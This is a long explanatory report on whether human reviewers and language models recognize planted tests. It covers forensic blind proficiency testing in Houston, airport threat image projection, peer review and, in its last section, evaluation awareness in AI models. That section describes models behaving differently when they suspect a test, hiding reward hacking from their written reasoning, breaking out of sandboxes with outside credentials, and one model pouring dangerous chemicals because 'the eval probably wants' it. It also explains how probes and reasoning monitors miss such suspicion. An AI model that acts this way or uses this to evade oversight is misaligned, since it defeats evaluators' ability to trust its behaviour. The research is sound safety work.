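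A test's format can also create expectations. After firearms examiners wrongly matched 19% of the harder bullets in the 2023 test from Collaborative Testing Services, a committee of their professional association asked several of them what had gone wrong. Scurich and Albright report that some had assumed at least one bullet had to match. That assumption would have raised the examiners' catch rate if some bullets had matched, but none came from the known gun, so it could only produce errors.

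### Radiologists who did better in the clinic

Radiologists can perform worse in a study than in the clinic. In *The "laboratory" effect*, Gur and colleagues (2008) asked nine experienced radiologists to reread mammograms they had once read in the clinic, mixed with others that none of them had seen there. On average, they performed worse in the laboratory than they had in the clinic (P = .035), and their performance varied more from one radiologist to another. This suggests that knowing about a study isn't enough to make radiologists more accurate.

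This may reflect motivation, since a laboratory reading has no consequences for a patient. It may also reflect the help available to the radiologists. Soh, Lee and colleagues (2013) note in *Screening Mammography* that in two earlier studies where radiologists did better in the clinic, they had help there that they lacked in the test, such as computer-aided diagnosis or extra images.

Soh and colleagues tried to remove these differences. They gave ten expert readers sets of 200 mammograms that each reader had reported on in the clinic. Some readings took place at the reader's usual workstation and some in a laboratory that resembled it, with or without the woman's earlier mammograms. On a scale where 1 is perfect agreement, agreement between the test and clinical decisions was 0.72 to 0.73 with the earlier images and 0.69 without them. Another group of readers, who read one set twice under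 identical conditions, agreed with themselves at only 0.77, so much of the disagreement between clinic and test was ordinary inconsistency.

The median catch rate was higher in the tests than in the clinic, though not significantly, and Soh and colleagues warn that test conditions may inflate the test rate. Their choice of cases would also tend to raise it. Where possible, each set contained ten cancers that the reader had caught in the clinic and ten that the reader had missed, which fixed the clinical catch rate at about half. A reader who ordinarily catches more than half of all cancers would tend to do better on a second look, even if it were not a test. Evans and colleagues avoided this problem because both of their figures came from new readings of the same cases.

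Together, the mammography studies don't support a single correction for catch rates. Evans and colleagues found an 18-point difference when the proportion of cancers rose about fiftyfold. When Soh and colleagues included cancers in about one case in ten and kept the equipment the same, any effect of the test was too small to establish with ten readers.

### Peer reviewers and planted errors

Journal reviewers are the closest human parallel to reviewers of safety cases, because both look for faults in a long written argument and its evidence. Schroter and colleagues tested *BMJ* reviewers on published reports of randomized trials, with nine major errors added to each. The reviewers caught only 29% to 33% of the errors in each paper. The researchers removed the original authors' names before adding the errors, according to *A guide to performing a peer review of randomised controlled trials*.

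*Keep calm and carry on* reports that each paper also contained five minor errors and that between 418 and 522 reviewers read it. Reviewers differed widely in how many major errors they found. The lowest average was 2.58, with a standard deviation of 1.9, so a reviewer one standard deviation above the average found four or five major errors and a reviewer one below found at most one.

These reviewers had agreed to take part in a study, yet they missed about two-thirds of the major errors. If taking part made them more careful, their usual catch rate is even lower. The study can't show whether it did, because the researchers compared different kinds of training and had no group of reviewers who were unaware of the study.

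A figure for genuine flaws points in that direction. *Four Proposals to Help Improve the Medical Research Literature* cites a study in which peer reviewers identified a fifth of the reporting deficiencies in a group of randomized trials, 9 to 13 percentage points below the catch rate for planted errors. But a reporting deficiency is often a missing detail, which reviewers may notice but not bother to mention, so the two rates could differ this much even if reviewers worked equally hard on both.

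In one randomized trial, Van Rooyen and colleagues told some *BMJ* reviewers that a study was taking place and left others unaware of it. McCambridge and colleagues list the trial in their review among those that found no difference between the groups. It is the most direct evidence on whether being observed changes this kind of reviewing, although it measured the quality of the reviews and not the share of known errors that reviewers caught.

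The effect may be smaller in peer review than in hand washing. A nurse who skips hand washing knows how to do it, so a reminder is enough, but a referee who misses a flaw in a trial's design may not know enough statistics to see it, however hard they look. Referees also expect faults in almost every manuscript, so being told about a study changes their expectations much less than a session with many cancers changes a radiologist's.

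Telling referees that a manuscript contains planted errors could have a larger effect than telling them about a study, but the *BMJ* trial did not test this. A referee with that warning might recalculate the percentages in a results table or look up a cited paper. Referees often skip these checks because they assume the authors got such things right.

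## Can human reviewers tell planted flaws from genuine ones?

Reviewers can scrutinize planted items more closely than others only if they can identify them better than chance. People who do the same work every day can sometimes do this from small clues. The best evidence comes from two long-running programmes that mix tests into ordinary work. The Houston Forensic Science Center slips invented cases into its analysts' work and records each one they report spotting. At many airports, a computer adds images of weapons to X-rays of passengers' bags.

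### Inventing a case in Houston

The Houston centre began its programme in September 2015 with blood-alcohol tests and extended it to other departments over the next three years. According to Hundl and colleagues, a member of the quality division starts each case by inventing a suspect, taking a false name and date of birth from a website, a Houston address from an online map, and a case number from the police department's records system.

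The evidence depends on the department. For drink-driving cases, the division buys blood with a known alcohol concentration, removes the vendor's label and seals the tubes in the kit police officers use. For fingerprint cases, staff leave their own prints on a surface. The local police database holds five sets of staff prints under false names, so a search can find a match. For firearms cases, managers fire bullets from guns in the centre's reference collection or from guns the police are about to destroy.

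Staff then take the evidence to the police property room, where it receives a police barcode like any other item. Analysts can see who requested the work, so several police officers have let the division submit requests in their names. The division tells the officer about each request, because an analyst might call with a question and an officer who had never heard of the case would reveal that it was a test.

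By the end of 2018, the division had submitted 973 samples and analysts had completed 901. Forty of the completed samples were firearms cases in which an examiner knowingly rechecked a colleague's work without seeing the colleague's conclusions. Analysts recognized 51 of the other 861 (about 6%) as tests.

| Department | Tests completed | Tests identified | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Toxicology | 381 | 13 | 3% |
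| Seized drugs | 284 | 31 | 11% |
| Fingerprint comparison | 107 | 1 | 1% |
| Developing fingerprints on objects | 34 | 3 | 9% |
| Firearms | 25 | 3 | 12% |
| DNA and other biology | 16 | 0 | 0% |
| Phones, audio and video | 14 | 0 | 0% |

Seized drugs accounted for most of the discoveries. The share in firearms was about as high, but it rests on only three cases.

### What gave the tests away

The first drug samples came from a commercial supplier and did not look like the drugs sold in Houston, which the analysts handled every day. The division later switched to confiscated drugs that the police were due to destroy. On another occasion, two analysts who worked near each other tested portions of the same sample at the same time. They compared their charts, saw that the charts were almost identical, and realized both cases were tests.

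In toxicology, neat handwriting revealed that some cases were tests, so staff began writing with their non-dominant hand. Several kits with consecutive case numbers also arrived together and went into the same batch. One firearms examiner recognized a gun from the reference collection, and another thought the fired evidence looked "too clean". A crowbar had fingerprints in places where nobody would normally hold it. In one fingerprint case, the custody record showed that the quality division had held the item.

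Most of these clues don't help an analyst find the right answer. Neat handwriting on a form, for example, doesn't show how much alcohol is in the blood. Such a clue can raise the catch rate only by prompting more care, so it matters when the analyst notices it. Handwriting, packaging and case numbers are visible before the analysis begins, but the two matching charts appeared only after the analysts had run their tests, when extra care would have meant repeating the tests. Hundl and colleagues don't count early and late discoveries separately.

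Examiners discovered some tests through little more than hunches. One examiner thought a gun "smelled familiar" while she was test-firing it and concluded that the case was a test. She was right, although she had never examined that gun before.

### Why 51 is a minimum

The centre wanted analysts to report these discoveries because each one helped it make the next case more convincing, so it offered a gift card for a correct guess and charged $1 for a wrong one. Analysts also had to explain their guesses. Hundl and colleagues acknowledge that the incentive made analysts hyperaware of the programme.

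These terms favoured guessing, because if the card was worth $5, an analyst would gain on average by reporting any case they thought at least 17% likely to be a test. The reward therefore probably led analysts to report some fairly weak suspicions. But some analysts may have had a hunch they couldn't give a reason for, or may not have thought a coffee was worth the trouble. An analyst who had learned to spot the division's mistakes might also have kept quiet so that it would go on making them. And an analyst who thought a case was only 10% likely to be a test might not have reported it but could still have taken more care over it. So 6% is a lower bound on the share of tests that aroused suspicion, which is r in the earlier model.

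The results table doesn't include wrong guesses, which would have given some idea of f, the share of genuine cases that analysts suspect are planted. Hyperaware analysts may have suspected many genuine cases and taken more care over those too, which would have narrowed any gap between planted and genuine cases.

Recognition at the reported rate would inflate reviewers' scores only slightly. Suppose a reviewer catches 95% of flaws when suspicious and 50% otherwise, as in the earlier worked example, and never suspects a genuine case. If they recognize 6% of the tests, their score overstates their ordinary catch rate by less than 3 points. At the 11% rate in seized drugs, the overstatement is about 5 points. If analysts had actually suspected 18% of tests, three times the 6% they reported, it would be about 8 points.

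### A record without failures

Every result was satisfactory, so the programme can't show how much blinding changes accuracy. Measuring that would require a comparison, such as sending identical samples openly and blind, and a test hard enough that some people fail it. With no failures in 810 unrecognized tests, the underlying failure rate on such cases is probably below 0.4%, so extra care could improve accuracy very little. The analysts may have been excellent, or the cases may have been too easy to distinguish excellent work from adequate work.

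A case could also be rated satisfactory without a correct answer. If no fingerprints appeared on an object, the case passed as long as the analyst had used the right techniques in the right order. In one drugs case, the supervisor and the analyst both overlooked a ticked box for fingerprint work. They went ahead with the drug analysis, which voided the fingerprint request. The centre added a third check to prevent a repeat, but still counted every case as satisfactory.

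The quality division made mistakes too. One analyst correctly reported methamphetamine and cocaine in a sample that was supposed to contain only cocaine. The division had contaminated the sample while preparing it. A tester with a less carefully prepared answer key would have recorded the methamphetamine finding as a false alarm.

### Deliberately harder cases

Later results from Houston are more varied, partly because the centre chose to make some tests difficult. *Blind testing in firearms* covers 51 cases reported between December 2015 and June 2021. Examiners compared bullets and cartridge cases to decide whether the same gun had fired them. Some of the bullets came from Glock pistols, which mark bullets poorly, and about half of the comparisons involved two guns of the same class.

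The examiners never matched items from different guns and never ruled out a true match, but the paper reports that they called 225 of 558 comparisons (40.3%) inconclusive. The 558 include 29 items unsuitable for comparison, which had no match or mismatch to find. Examiners called 43% of the 529 comparisons with a definite true answer inconclusive. The rate was 31% for pairs from the same gun and 74% for pairs from different guns.

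The centre does not count an inconclusive answer as an error if the evidence is too poor to support a decision, so it again rated every result satisfactory. A tester who required the true answer would have given the examiners 57%. The same choice arises when a document reviewer writes that a claim "may need more support", which can be scored as either catching the flaw or missing it.

According to the paper, examiners may reach inconclusive answers at a different rate in real work than they did on these difficult cases. The planted material may have been harder than ordinary casework, which would make the score too low even if nobody recognized a test.

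Fingerprint examiners also had mixed results. *Latent Print Quality in Blind Proficiency Testing* (Gardner, Neuman and Kelley, 2021) covers 376 prints from 144 of the Houston centre's blind cases. Examiners reached the correct conclusion for 51% of the prints and never linked a print to the wrong person. For another 41%, they reported no match although the right person's prints were in the police database.

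Most of those misses occurred because the search software didn't list the right person. Examiners compare a print with candidates that the software lists, and when the source of the print was in the database, the list included that person only about 42% of the time. Examiners overlooked a correct candidate just twice. An open test that gave examiners two prints to compare would have left out the software search.

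Examiners also did much better on clearer prints. According to a breakdown published in 2025 by CSAFE, the research centre that funded the work, they were correct on 68% of the clearest prints, 54% of the middling ones and 31% of the poorest. The quality division could therefore have raised the overall score from 51% to about 68% by using only the clearest prints, or lowered it to about 31% by using only the poorest, without changing the examiners or the blinding.

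*Solving Daubert's Dilemma for the Forensic Sciences Through Blind Testing* predicts that the programme will provide the error rates that US courts look for under *Daubert*, a 1993 Supreme Court ruling on scientific evidence. The programme can provide an error rate for the cases that the quality division makes. Applying that rate to real evidence requires knowing that those cases are about as difficult as real ones, and the division made the firearms cases difficult on purpose.

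The programme is still running. A chart in Houston Forensic Science Center's *Board of Directors Meeting* (2026) shows 362 blind samples submitted in 2025, slightly more than the annual goal. The *HFSC Quality Manual* (2025) allows staff to reuse samples in other cases, which saves effort but means analysts may see the same item twice. Realistic samples also carry risks. Minutes of the Texas Forensic Science Commission (2025) record that the centre had accidentally uploaded two DNA profiles from blind tests to CODIS, the national DNA database.

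### Fictional threats in airport X-rays

Airports can test their staff far more often, because a computer makes the tests. Threat image projection merges a pre-recorded X-ray image of a bomb, gun or knife with the X-ray of a real passenger's bag while a security screener is inspecting it. Airports typically do this to between 1% and 4% of bags. Besides measuring performance, the images are meant to counter the prevalence effect, since a screener may never see a real bomb.

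A screener who suspects a threat presses a button, and the system immediately shows whether it projected one. If it did, the screener inspects the bag again without the false image. If it did not, staff search the bag. The system also alerts screeners when they miss a projected threat, as Hofer and Schwaninger (2005) describe in *Using Threat Image Projection Data for Assessing Individual Screener Performance*.

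The screener therefore finds out after every projection that it was a test, and over months can learn what projections look like. The feedback also affects genuine alarms, because a screener who presses the button and reads that there was no projection may wrongly conclude that the bag is safe, when it could contain a real threat.

The European Union requires extra training for screeners who fall below a set catch rate, and some airports reward or penalize staff according to their scores. So screeners have good reason to get better at catching projected threats, whether or not this makes them better at catching real ones.

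### Good at ranking, worse at measuring

In *Reliability and validity of threat image projection data*, Buser, Schwaninger and colleagues (2025) analysed about 1.2 million projections seen by 728 screeners at a European airport over four years. The target was to show a projection in 2.9% of bags. The airport also ran more realistic covert tests, in which auditors tried to carry real prohibited items through security. The researchers compared the results of nearly 1,200 of these tests, involving about 470 screeners, with the same screeners' projection scores from the six months before and after.

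Screeners caught 79% of the items in the covert tests and a higher share of projected threats. The average projection score stayed below 90% for the first two and a half years and then rose further, so the gap was probably around ten points. Buser and colleagues warn against expecting a screener who scores 90% on projections to catch 90% of real threats.

However, screeners who did better on projections also did better in covert tests. Each additional standard deviation in projection score was associated with about 1.5 times the odds of passing a covert test. Given the 79% average, a screener one standard deviation above the mean would pass about 85% of covert tests, and a screener one standard deviation below would pass about 72%. Projection scores overstated how many threats screeners caught but still helped identify the better screeners.

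A planted-flaw test can still rank reviewers correctly if it inflates everyone's score by a similar amount. The ranking can change if some reviewers are much better than others at recognizing tests, because a mediocre reviewer who often recognizes projections could then outscore a careful one. At this airport, any such differences were too small to hide the relationship between projection and covert test scores. Earlier evidence was mixed. Buser and colleagues cite a 2017 study by Mitroff and colleagues that found a correlation of 0.31 between the two scores in one dataset and none in another.

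Ranking individuals also takes many more tests than most people would expect. Statisticians describe the consistency of a score by its reliability, the share of the variation between people's scores that reflects real differences and not chance. If a test has reliability R, then a test k times as long has reliability

kR / (1 + (k − 1)R).

In the first six months of the data, 93 projections per screener gave a reliability of 0.7, which is enough to compare groups. Buser and colleagues recommend at least 0.8 where a score has consequences for a person, which took 159 projections. By the same formula, 20 projections would have given about 0.33, so two-thirds of the variation in scores would have been due to chance. A set of 20 planted flaws in a document could be similarly unreliable, although the exact reliability depends on how much the reviewers really differ.

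The number of projections needed to reach 0.7 rose over time, to 189 in the last six months. Screeners had become harder to tell apart because so many scored close to the maximum, not because their scores were more erratic. Buser and colleagues could not tell whether the screeners had become more skilled or remembered the images. The airport used two libraries of about 1,000 images each and replaced at least 10% a year. The average screener saw 345 projections every six months, so someone who stayed for all four years would have seen about 2,760.

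The 79% comes from covert tests, which are more realistic but still planted flaws, so it is not the catch rate for real threats either. It depends heavily on what the auditors carry and how they pack it. The coefficients that Buser and colleagues report imply that, at one of the checkpoints, an average screener would catch a gun in 82% of the easiest tests and 35% of the hardest. These difficulty ratings are also questionable, because the airport's team reviewed them after learning the result and may have been inclined to rate a missed item as hard.

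Security screeners can also learn covert testers' methods. *Covert Testing*, an archived page from the US Transportation Security Administration, describes officers who adapt until they consistently discover these methods, after which the testers devise harder ones.

### Recognizable or merely easy

Screeners caught more projections than covert items, and the likelier explanations are that projected threats are easier to see or that screeners recognize them as projections. The other two causes of a gap, being observed and expecting threats, are unlikely to explain the difference because both are present whether the next item is projected or real. Screeners know that the system monitors them, and a projection can appear in any bag.

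Projected threats often look wrong. Riz à Porta, Sterchi and Schwaninger (2022), in *How Realistic Is Threat Image Projection for X-ray Baggage Screening?*, asked 51 screeners to rate 600 projected images from a European airport. The screeners judged that 24% contained a visible artefact of how the computer had made the image, such as a bomb that passed through the heel of a shoe or sat at an angle nothing else in the bag shared. They judged that 26% showed an unrealistic scenario, such as a weapon nobody had tried to hide, and that 34% had at least one of these problems.

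Problems were much more common when the computer projected the threat onto loose items in a tray (65% of images) than when it projected the threat into a bag or suitcase (8%).

These percentages don't measure how often screeners recognize a projection at work. Every image in the study contained a projected threat, and the raters knew it. The study had no images of real threats for comparison, so we don't know how many of those the raters would also have called artificial. A real gun in an untidy bag may also lie at an odd angle. The answers depended on the question too, since screeners said that only 14% of the images looked artificial in general but found artefacts in 24% when they considered specific kinds. Screeners at work, however, have had feedback on hundreds of projections and may notice things that they can't easily describe to a researcher.

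Riz à Porta and colleagues also compared the ratings of images with threats projected into bags with how often screeners across the airport had missed the same threat image over a year. Images with frequently missed threats tended to look more realistic, with correlations of between −0.17 and −0.29 for the different kinds of problem. This fits the idea that artefacts help screeners to catch a threat, but it fits equally well with the idea that an obvious threat, such as a gun lying openly in a tray, is easier both to catch and to recognise as a test because it looks out of place.

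The artefacts that screeners reported give some reason to favour easiness. A screener normally has to notice a bomb before noticing that it is floating at an odd angle, so that clue comes too late to help with the search. A bright halo or unnaturally sharp edges could draw the eye before the screener knew what the object was. But no screener in the preliminary interviews had seen a halo, and none of the 600 images had an average rating that indicated a problem with edges, colour or resolution.

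Recognizing a projection could still help a screener after the search, when deciding whether to report an ambiguous shape. An odd angle may suggest that the shape is a projection and that pressing the button will earn a hit. This would lower the threshold for reporting projected threats but not real ones. False alarm data might help reveal such a shift, but the system in Buser and colleagues' study recorded only the total number of rejected bags, many of which were rejected only for too much liquid or a laptop that should have been in a separate tray.

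## Do language models recognize tests and act on it?

Airport screeners and forensic analysts learn a tester's habits on the job, but a language model may know a good deal about testing before it starts, because its training data can include published tests and papers about them. Researchers use the term "evaluation awareness" for three things that need to be measured separately: a model may tell a test from real use when asked, it may remark unprompted that a situation looks like a test, and it may behave differently because it suspects one.

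Recognition and remarks are evidence about r and f from the earlier algebra, the shares of planted and genuine cases that arouse suspicion, but only a change in behaviour is evidence about h − b, the improvement that suspicion brings.

Most of the experiments also test whether a model will do something harmful, such as sabotaging a project, when given the opportunity. Researchers rarely test whether a model that suspects a test finds more mistakes in someone else's work.

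### Telling a test from real use when asked

The simplest method is to show a model a transcript and ask whether it came from a test. Needham and colleagues (2025) did this with 1,000 transcripts from 61 datasets in *Large Language Models Often Know When They Are Being Evaluated*. They scored the answers by the area under the ROC curve (AUC), which is the chance that a model rates a random test transcript as more test-like than a random real one. Random guessing would give 0.5. Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 0.83, and the human comparison group scored 0.92.

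If the ratings follow the normal curves used earlier for radiologists, a judge with an AUC of 0.83 who wrongly suspects 10% of real transcripts would spot about 53% of the tests. With r at 0.53, f at 0.10, and the values of h and b from the earlier worked example, a reviewer's score would be about 19 points too high. But these models sorted whole transcripts from different sources, which may be much easier than picking out a planted flaw. Exam questions and real conversations differ in subject, format and tidiness, so a model could tell them apart without any subtle sense of being tested.

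The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) removed many of these differences in a study of coding agents. In *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study*, Souly, Kirk and colleagues (2026) summarized tasks from records of the institute's own staff using Claude Code. They then reran those tasks in a simulation, where a second language model played the user and produced the output of the computer's tools. They also copied Claude Code's tools and the way it manages a conversation.

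Three Claude models then saw pairs of transcripts, one real and one simulated, and had to identify the simulated one. Most did worse than chance. The best, a preview version of Claude Opus 4.5, was right 62% of the time. Writing style may have helped it, because all the real transcripts came from Claude Sonnet 4.5, while the simulated ones each model saw were its own.

The disguise worked less well when the researchers changed the tasks to test whether models would sabotage AI safety research, which was their actual aim. In these scenarios, the tested model had to help change or monitor an AI model, sometimes itself. All three models could tell the scenarios from the institute's ordinary coding work, and they often gave the high stakes as the reason.

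Souly and colleagues therefore distinguish suspicion that comes from the environment, such as an implausible file listing, from suspicion that comes from the task. Planting a flaw in a safety case can raise both kinds. Realistic formatting and an ordinary request deal with the first, but they can't hide a glaring hole in the main argument, which is part of the task. Suspicion from the task does no harm if holes in genuine safety cases provoke it just as often.

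The institute's result covers coding work at one organization, so it doesn't show that simulated and real use look alike everywhere. OpenAI has tried a related idea with its own users' conversations. A more basic limitation is that asking a model about testing raises a possibility it may never have considered while it worked. Its answer shows what it can work out when prompted. That is an upper limit on r only if the question draws out everything the model noticed.

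### Remarks in the model's own reasoning

Many models write out their reasoning before they answer. Researchers can have a second model read this text and flag any mention of a test, which avoids asking the first model a leading question. Developers have relied heavily on this measure since 2025, when Claude Sonnet 4.5 started telling its testers that it suspected a test. Nolan (2025), in *‘I think you’re testing me’*, reports that the model told safety researchers it would prefer that they "were just honest about what's happening".

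Such remarks led Anthropic to omit full results on three extreme scenarios, involving blackmail, attempted murder and a frame-up, from its report on Claude Haiku 4.5. According to Anthropic's explanation, quoted in Willison (2025), the model had often written that the scenarios looked like tests. Anthropic expected that the model had recognized many more tests without saying so, and did not trust the results to show how it would behave in real emergencies.

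In the AISI scenarios, Sonnet 4.5 mentioned the possibility of a test in 26.5% of cases without extended reasoning and 36.3% with it. The Opus 4.5 preview did so in 12.7% and 17.1%. These figures count every mention, including hypothetical ones, and models often raised the possibility and then carried on as if the situation were real. GPT-5 never mentioned a test, but this is very weak evidence that it didn't suspect one, because the researchers couldn't read its reasoning.

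The simulation can also distort the count of how often the tested model becomes suspicious, because the model running the simulation could go back and try a different approach when that happened. Counting only the final version of each conversation would miss much of this suspicion, so Souly and colleagues report several counts.

Developers' reports from 2026 mostly show such remarks becoming more common. In the system card for Claude Sonnet 5, the technical and safety report published with the model, Anthropic reports significantly more of them than in earlier models. Both versions of its November model, Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2, voiced suspicion more often than any other recent Claude model, according to Help Net Security's *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (2026). Anthropic acknowledges that this makes their behaviour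 in real use harder to predict.

OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) has a section on "verbalized metagaming", reasoning in which a model considers how someone will grade or reward it. This is broader than suspecting a test, since a model can think about grading without believing its situation is artificial. Forkast reports that Apollo Research, an outside testing group, found evaluation awareness in 41.1% of GPT-6 Astra's samples when the model was reasoning at length. In *Gemini 4 Argon*, the blogger thezvi describes evaluation awareness as much higher for Google's latest large model, with mixed evidence on whether it matters.

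These figures don't support a ranking of the developers, because the tests differ in their scenarios, in what counts as a mention and in how much of the reasoning the testers could read. For example, Claude Fable 5.2 set Anthropic's record for voiced suspicion but showed none in a robot experiment published the same month, where the researcher could read only summaries of its reasoning. The robot tasks may have been more convincing, or the summaries may have left the suspicion out.

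### Suspicion that models don't write down

A drop in how often models mention testing is just as hard to interpret. *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* (Donnelly, Chapple and colleagues, 2026) describes tests in which AISI compared Claude Opus 4.5 with its successor, Opus 4.6. When the testers asked afterwards, Opus 4.5 identified 12.5% of the tests and Opus 4.6 identified 45.5%. But Opus 4.5 brought up testing unprompted in 11.0% of conversations, while Opus 4.6 did so in 2.3%. Someone who looked only at these unprompted remarks would have concluded that the newer model was much less aware of tests.

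Training can teach a model to stop mentioning something it still does. Google found an example in a small training run that was not part of any production model. The run included a penalty for reward hacking, which means earning a high score through a shortcut the developers didn't intend. Google had mistakenly let that penalty affect the model's written reasoning.

*Vincent Cheng's Shortform* (Cheng, 2026) quotes results from Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026). Over the course of training, words associated with reward hacking became 61% less frequent in the model's reasoning, while signs of reward hacking in its solutions increased by 26%. The share of hacks that the model didn't mention rose from 11.2% to 36.4%. In a comparable run where the reasoning was hidden during scoring, the rate at which the model mentioned hacks stayed about the same, which suggests that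 penalizing the visible reasoning caused the omissions.

Anyone who judged the first run by its wording would have thought the model was improving. That case concerns shortcuts, not suspicion of tests, but a model that loses points for writing "this looks like a test" could similarly learn to stop writing it without changing its behavior. Developers can cause this unintentionally. According to Redwood Research's *Anthropic repeatedly accidentally trained against the CoT, demonstrating inadequate processes*, Anthropic accidentally exposed the reasoning of Claude Mythos Preview to its training signal in about 8% of training episodes. ("CoT" stands for chain of thought, a model's written reasoning.) It is unknown whether anything similar explains the drop between Opus 4.5 and 4.6.

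If the text can't be trusted, researchers can look at the model's internal activity. As a model processes a prompt, each of its layers produces a long list of numbers, called activations. A linear probe looks for a pattern in them that distinguishes tests from real use. One way to build it is to record the activations for prompts that describe a test and for prompts that describe a real user, average each group, and subtract:

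v = average for test prompts − average for real-use prompts.

The probe then scores a new prompt by how far the model's activations on it point in the direction v. The score is hard to check because the model may not notice that a prompt came from a test, and asking whether it noticed changes the prompt.

Donnelly and colleagues got around this by training a model to put the symbol § in its reply whenever it believes it is being tested. They trained Qwen3.5-27B, a model with downloadable weights, on about 164,000 invented documents describing a family of AI models that behave this way. Further training taught the model not to mention testing in its reasoning but to keep the symbol in its answers. The researchers then told the model that it belonged to this family and gave it questions from 16 sets of tests and real conversations.

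On MMLU, a set of multiple-choice exam questions, the model added the symbol to 99.7% of its answers but mentioned test questions in only 17% of its reasoning. On HarmBench, a set of harmful requests, it used the symbol 5% of the time. It mainly reacted to prompts that looked like exam questions. The original model had sometimes remarked that a request seemed designed to test its safety, but use of the symbol did not correlate with those remarks.

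The researchers then tried to predict the symbol from activations recorded before it appeared. They used probes and two newer tools: the Jacobian Lens, which translates activations into the words they make more likely, and an activation oracle, a second model that answers questions about the first one's activations. On four sets of prompts, the best version of each had a median AUC of 0.66 for probes, 0.72 for the lens and 0.63 for the oracle. These figures overstate performance, since each is the best of many versions the researchers tried. One set of prompts also contained an accidental clue in its wording that almost gave the answer away.

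Under the same normal-curve assumption, a probe with an AUC of 0.66 that wrongly flags 10% of the answers where the reviewer did not suspect a test would detect only about 24% of the answers where it did. That is too few to correct a catch rate by discarding the cases the reviewer recognized as tests.

Anthropic's card for Claude Sonnet 5 seems more encouraging, because it describes the model's internal representations as largely able to distinguish tests from real use. But separating test prompts from real ones is easier than finding the particular answers in which the model suspected a test. A probe can separate the prompts by their format, whether or not the model infers anything from it. Donnelly and colleagues studied only one specially trained model, and their tools were built on the original model without knowledge of the symbol. A developer working on its own model might do better.

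### Suspicion and behaviour in the same runs

The easiest way to check whether suspicion affects behaviour is to compare the runs in which a model voiced suspicion with those in which it didn't. *SayDo* (Alt, 2026) made this comparison for models that control robots. Each of its eleven tasks combined a harmless-sounding instruction with a hidden danger. In one, an operator asks for a buffer solution, but the two stock bottles contain bleach and hydrochloric acid, which release chlorine gas when mixed.

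The model DeepSeek V4.1 Flash accounted for most of the voiced suspicion. It acted unsafely in 24% of the episodes where it suspected a test and 39% of those where it didn't. The other two models with downloadable weights, Kimi K3 and Qwen3.8-27B, were also safer when suspicious. Alt warns that tests may therefore underestimate how often robots would act unsafely in real use, but sees no systematic effect of suspicion on outcomes.

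The 15-point difference could arise even if suspicion had no effect, because the episodes with suspicion came disproportionately from the safer settings. Alt ran every task in several settings, from a chat about an imaginary robot to step-by-step control of a simulated arm. DeepSeek acted unsafely in 2% of the chat episodes and 80% of those with the simulated arm. Across the models whose reasoning Alt could read, suspicion was more common in the settings that called for a single answer (19%) than in those that called for a series of actions (6%).

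An invented example shows how much this could matter. DeepSeek had 440 single-answer episodes and 220 with a series of actions. Suppose a model with the same numbers of episodes acts unsafely in 20% of the first group and 70% of the second, whether or not it suspects a test. Suppose also that it suspects a test in 40% of the first group and 10% of the second. It would then act unsafely in 26% of the episodes where it suspects a test and 41% of the others. That is close to the difference Alt found, even though suspicion has no effect on this model's behavior. Comparing episodes within the same task and setting would be a fairer check.

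Comparisons between successive models have a similar weakness. Anthropic gave its models more than 1,800 problems in a deliberately weakened sandbox, a closed-off computing environment. The models could solve most of the problems only by breaking out. Help Net Security reports that Claude Mythos 5 used files or credentials from outside the sandbox in 39% of the problems, Mythos 5.1 in 21% and Mythos 5.2 in 3.1%. Mythos 5.2 is one of the two recent Claude models most suspicious of being tested. It may have behaved better because Anthropic trained it to respect the boundary or because it suspected a test, and these totals can't separate the two explanations.

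Suspecting a test doesn't always make a model more careful. In one of Alt's episodes with the bleach and acid, DeepSeek recognized "a simulated eval" and considered that refusing might be the correct response, but then reasoned that "the eval probably wants the pour done" and poured. According to a reader's comment on *testing gemini models for scheming tendencies*, that post also describes effects in both directions, with some models concluding that they were being tested on their ability to deceive and should pass. Because opposite effects can offset each other, the average effect can be small even when suspicion changes many individual decisions.

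### Raising and lowering suspicion

Experiments can avoid these problems by changing the suspicion and leaving the task alone. One method is to delete or insert a sentence about testing in the model's written reasoning, then let the model continue. Donnelly and colleagues cite two such studies with different results. Schoen and colleagues (2025), in *Stress Testing Deliberative Alignment for Anti-Scheming Training*, found that the edits changed how often models took covert actions. Knecht, Florin and Hagendorff (2026), in *Evaluation awareness in language models has limited effect on behaviour*, found small effects at most on the answers of several models with downloadable weights. The studies tested different behaviours and models, so their results can both be right. Editing the written reasoning cannot directly change a suspicion that the model never wrote down.

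Steering acts on the internal activity directly. Researchers take a direction such as v and add some of it to the model's activations a while the model is working:

new a = a + αv.

Steering with a positive α pushes the model towards treating a situation as a test, and a negative α pushes it towards treating the situation as real. Abdelnabi and Salem (2025) steered several models this way in *The Hawthorne Effect in Reasoning Models*. According to Donnelly and colleagues' summary, this changed the models' safety-related behaviour, but the size and direction of the change varied between models.

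Hua and colleagues (2026), in *Steering evaluation-aware language models to act like they are deployed*, trained a model to add labels called type hints to its Python code only when it believed it was being tested. Steering the model to act as if it were in real use made it write fewer of them. Because the researchers had created the link between belief and behaviour themselves, they could check that the steering worked. The experiment was not designed to show how strong that link is in ordinary models.

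Donnelly and colleagues ran a similar check on their own model and compared steering with telling the model that it was or wasn't being tested. The table shows how often the model added the § symbol.

| Prompts | No change | Told it is a test | Told it is not a test | Steered towards a test | Steered towards real use |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Exam questions (MMLU) | 99.7% | 99.9% | 0.1% | 99.9% | 90.6% |
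| Harmful requests (HarmBench) | 5.0% | 94.3% | 0.0% | 40.8% | 0.2% |
| Real users' chats (WildChat) | 14.8% | 62.1% | 0.2% | 37.5% | 0.9% |

Steering clearly had an effect, but it left the symbol on nine in ten exam answers. An ordinary model could likewise remain suspicious after being steered towards real use, so unchanged behaviour wouldn't show that suspicion didn't matter. Telling the model that it wasn't in a test worked much better here, but the same sentence could make a reviewer without such training suspicious about why it was included.

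The results also show that a direction can influence a model's behavior without predicting what the model would do without steering. Steering with the direction more than doubled the use of the symbol on real users' chats. As a probe, the same direction predicted which of those chats would get the symbol without steering no better than guessing, with an AUC of 0.48.

A change in behaviour under steering therefore shows that something in the direction v affects the behaviour, but it may not be suspicion alone. Prompts that describe a test could also be more formal or more closely associated with harmful requests, and adding v would add those qualities too. Strong steering can also make a model perform worse in general. Researchers can check for that by adding random directions of the same size and by measuring performance on unrelated tasks, but it is harder to find a direction that represents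 only suspicion.

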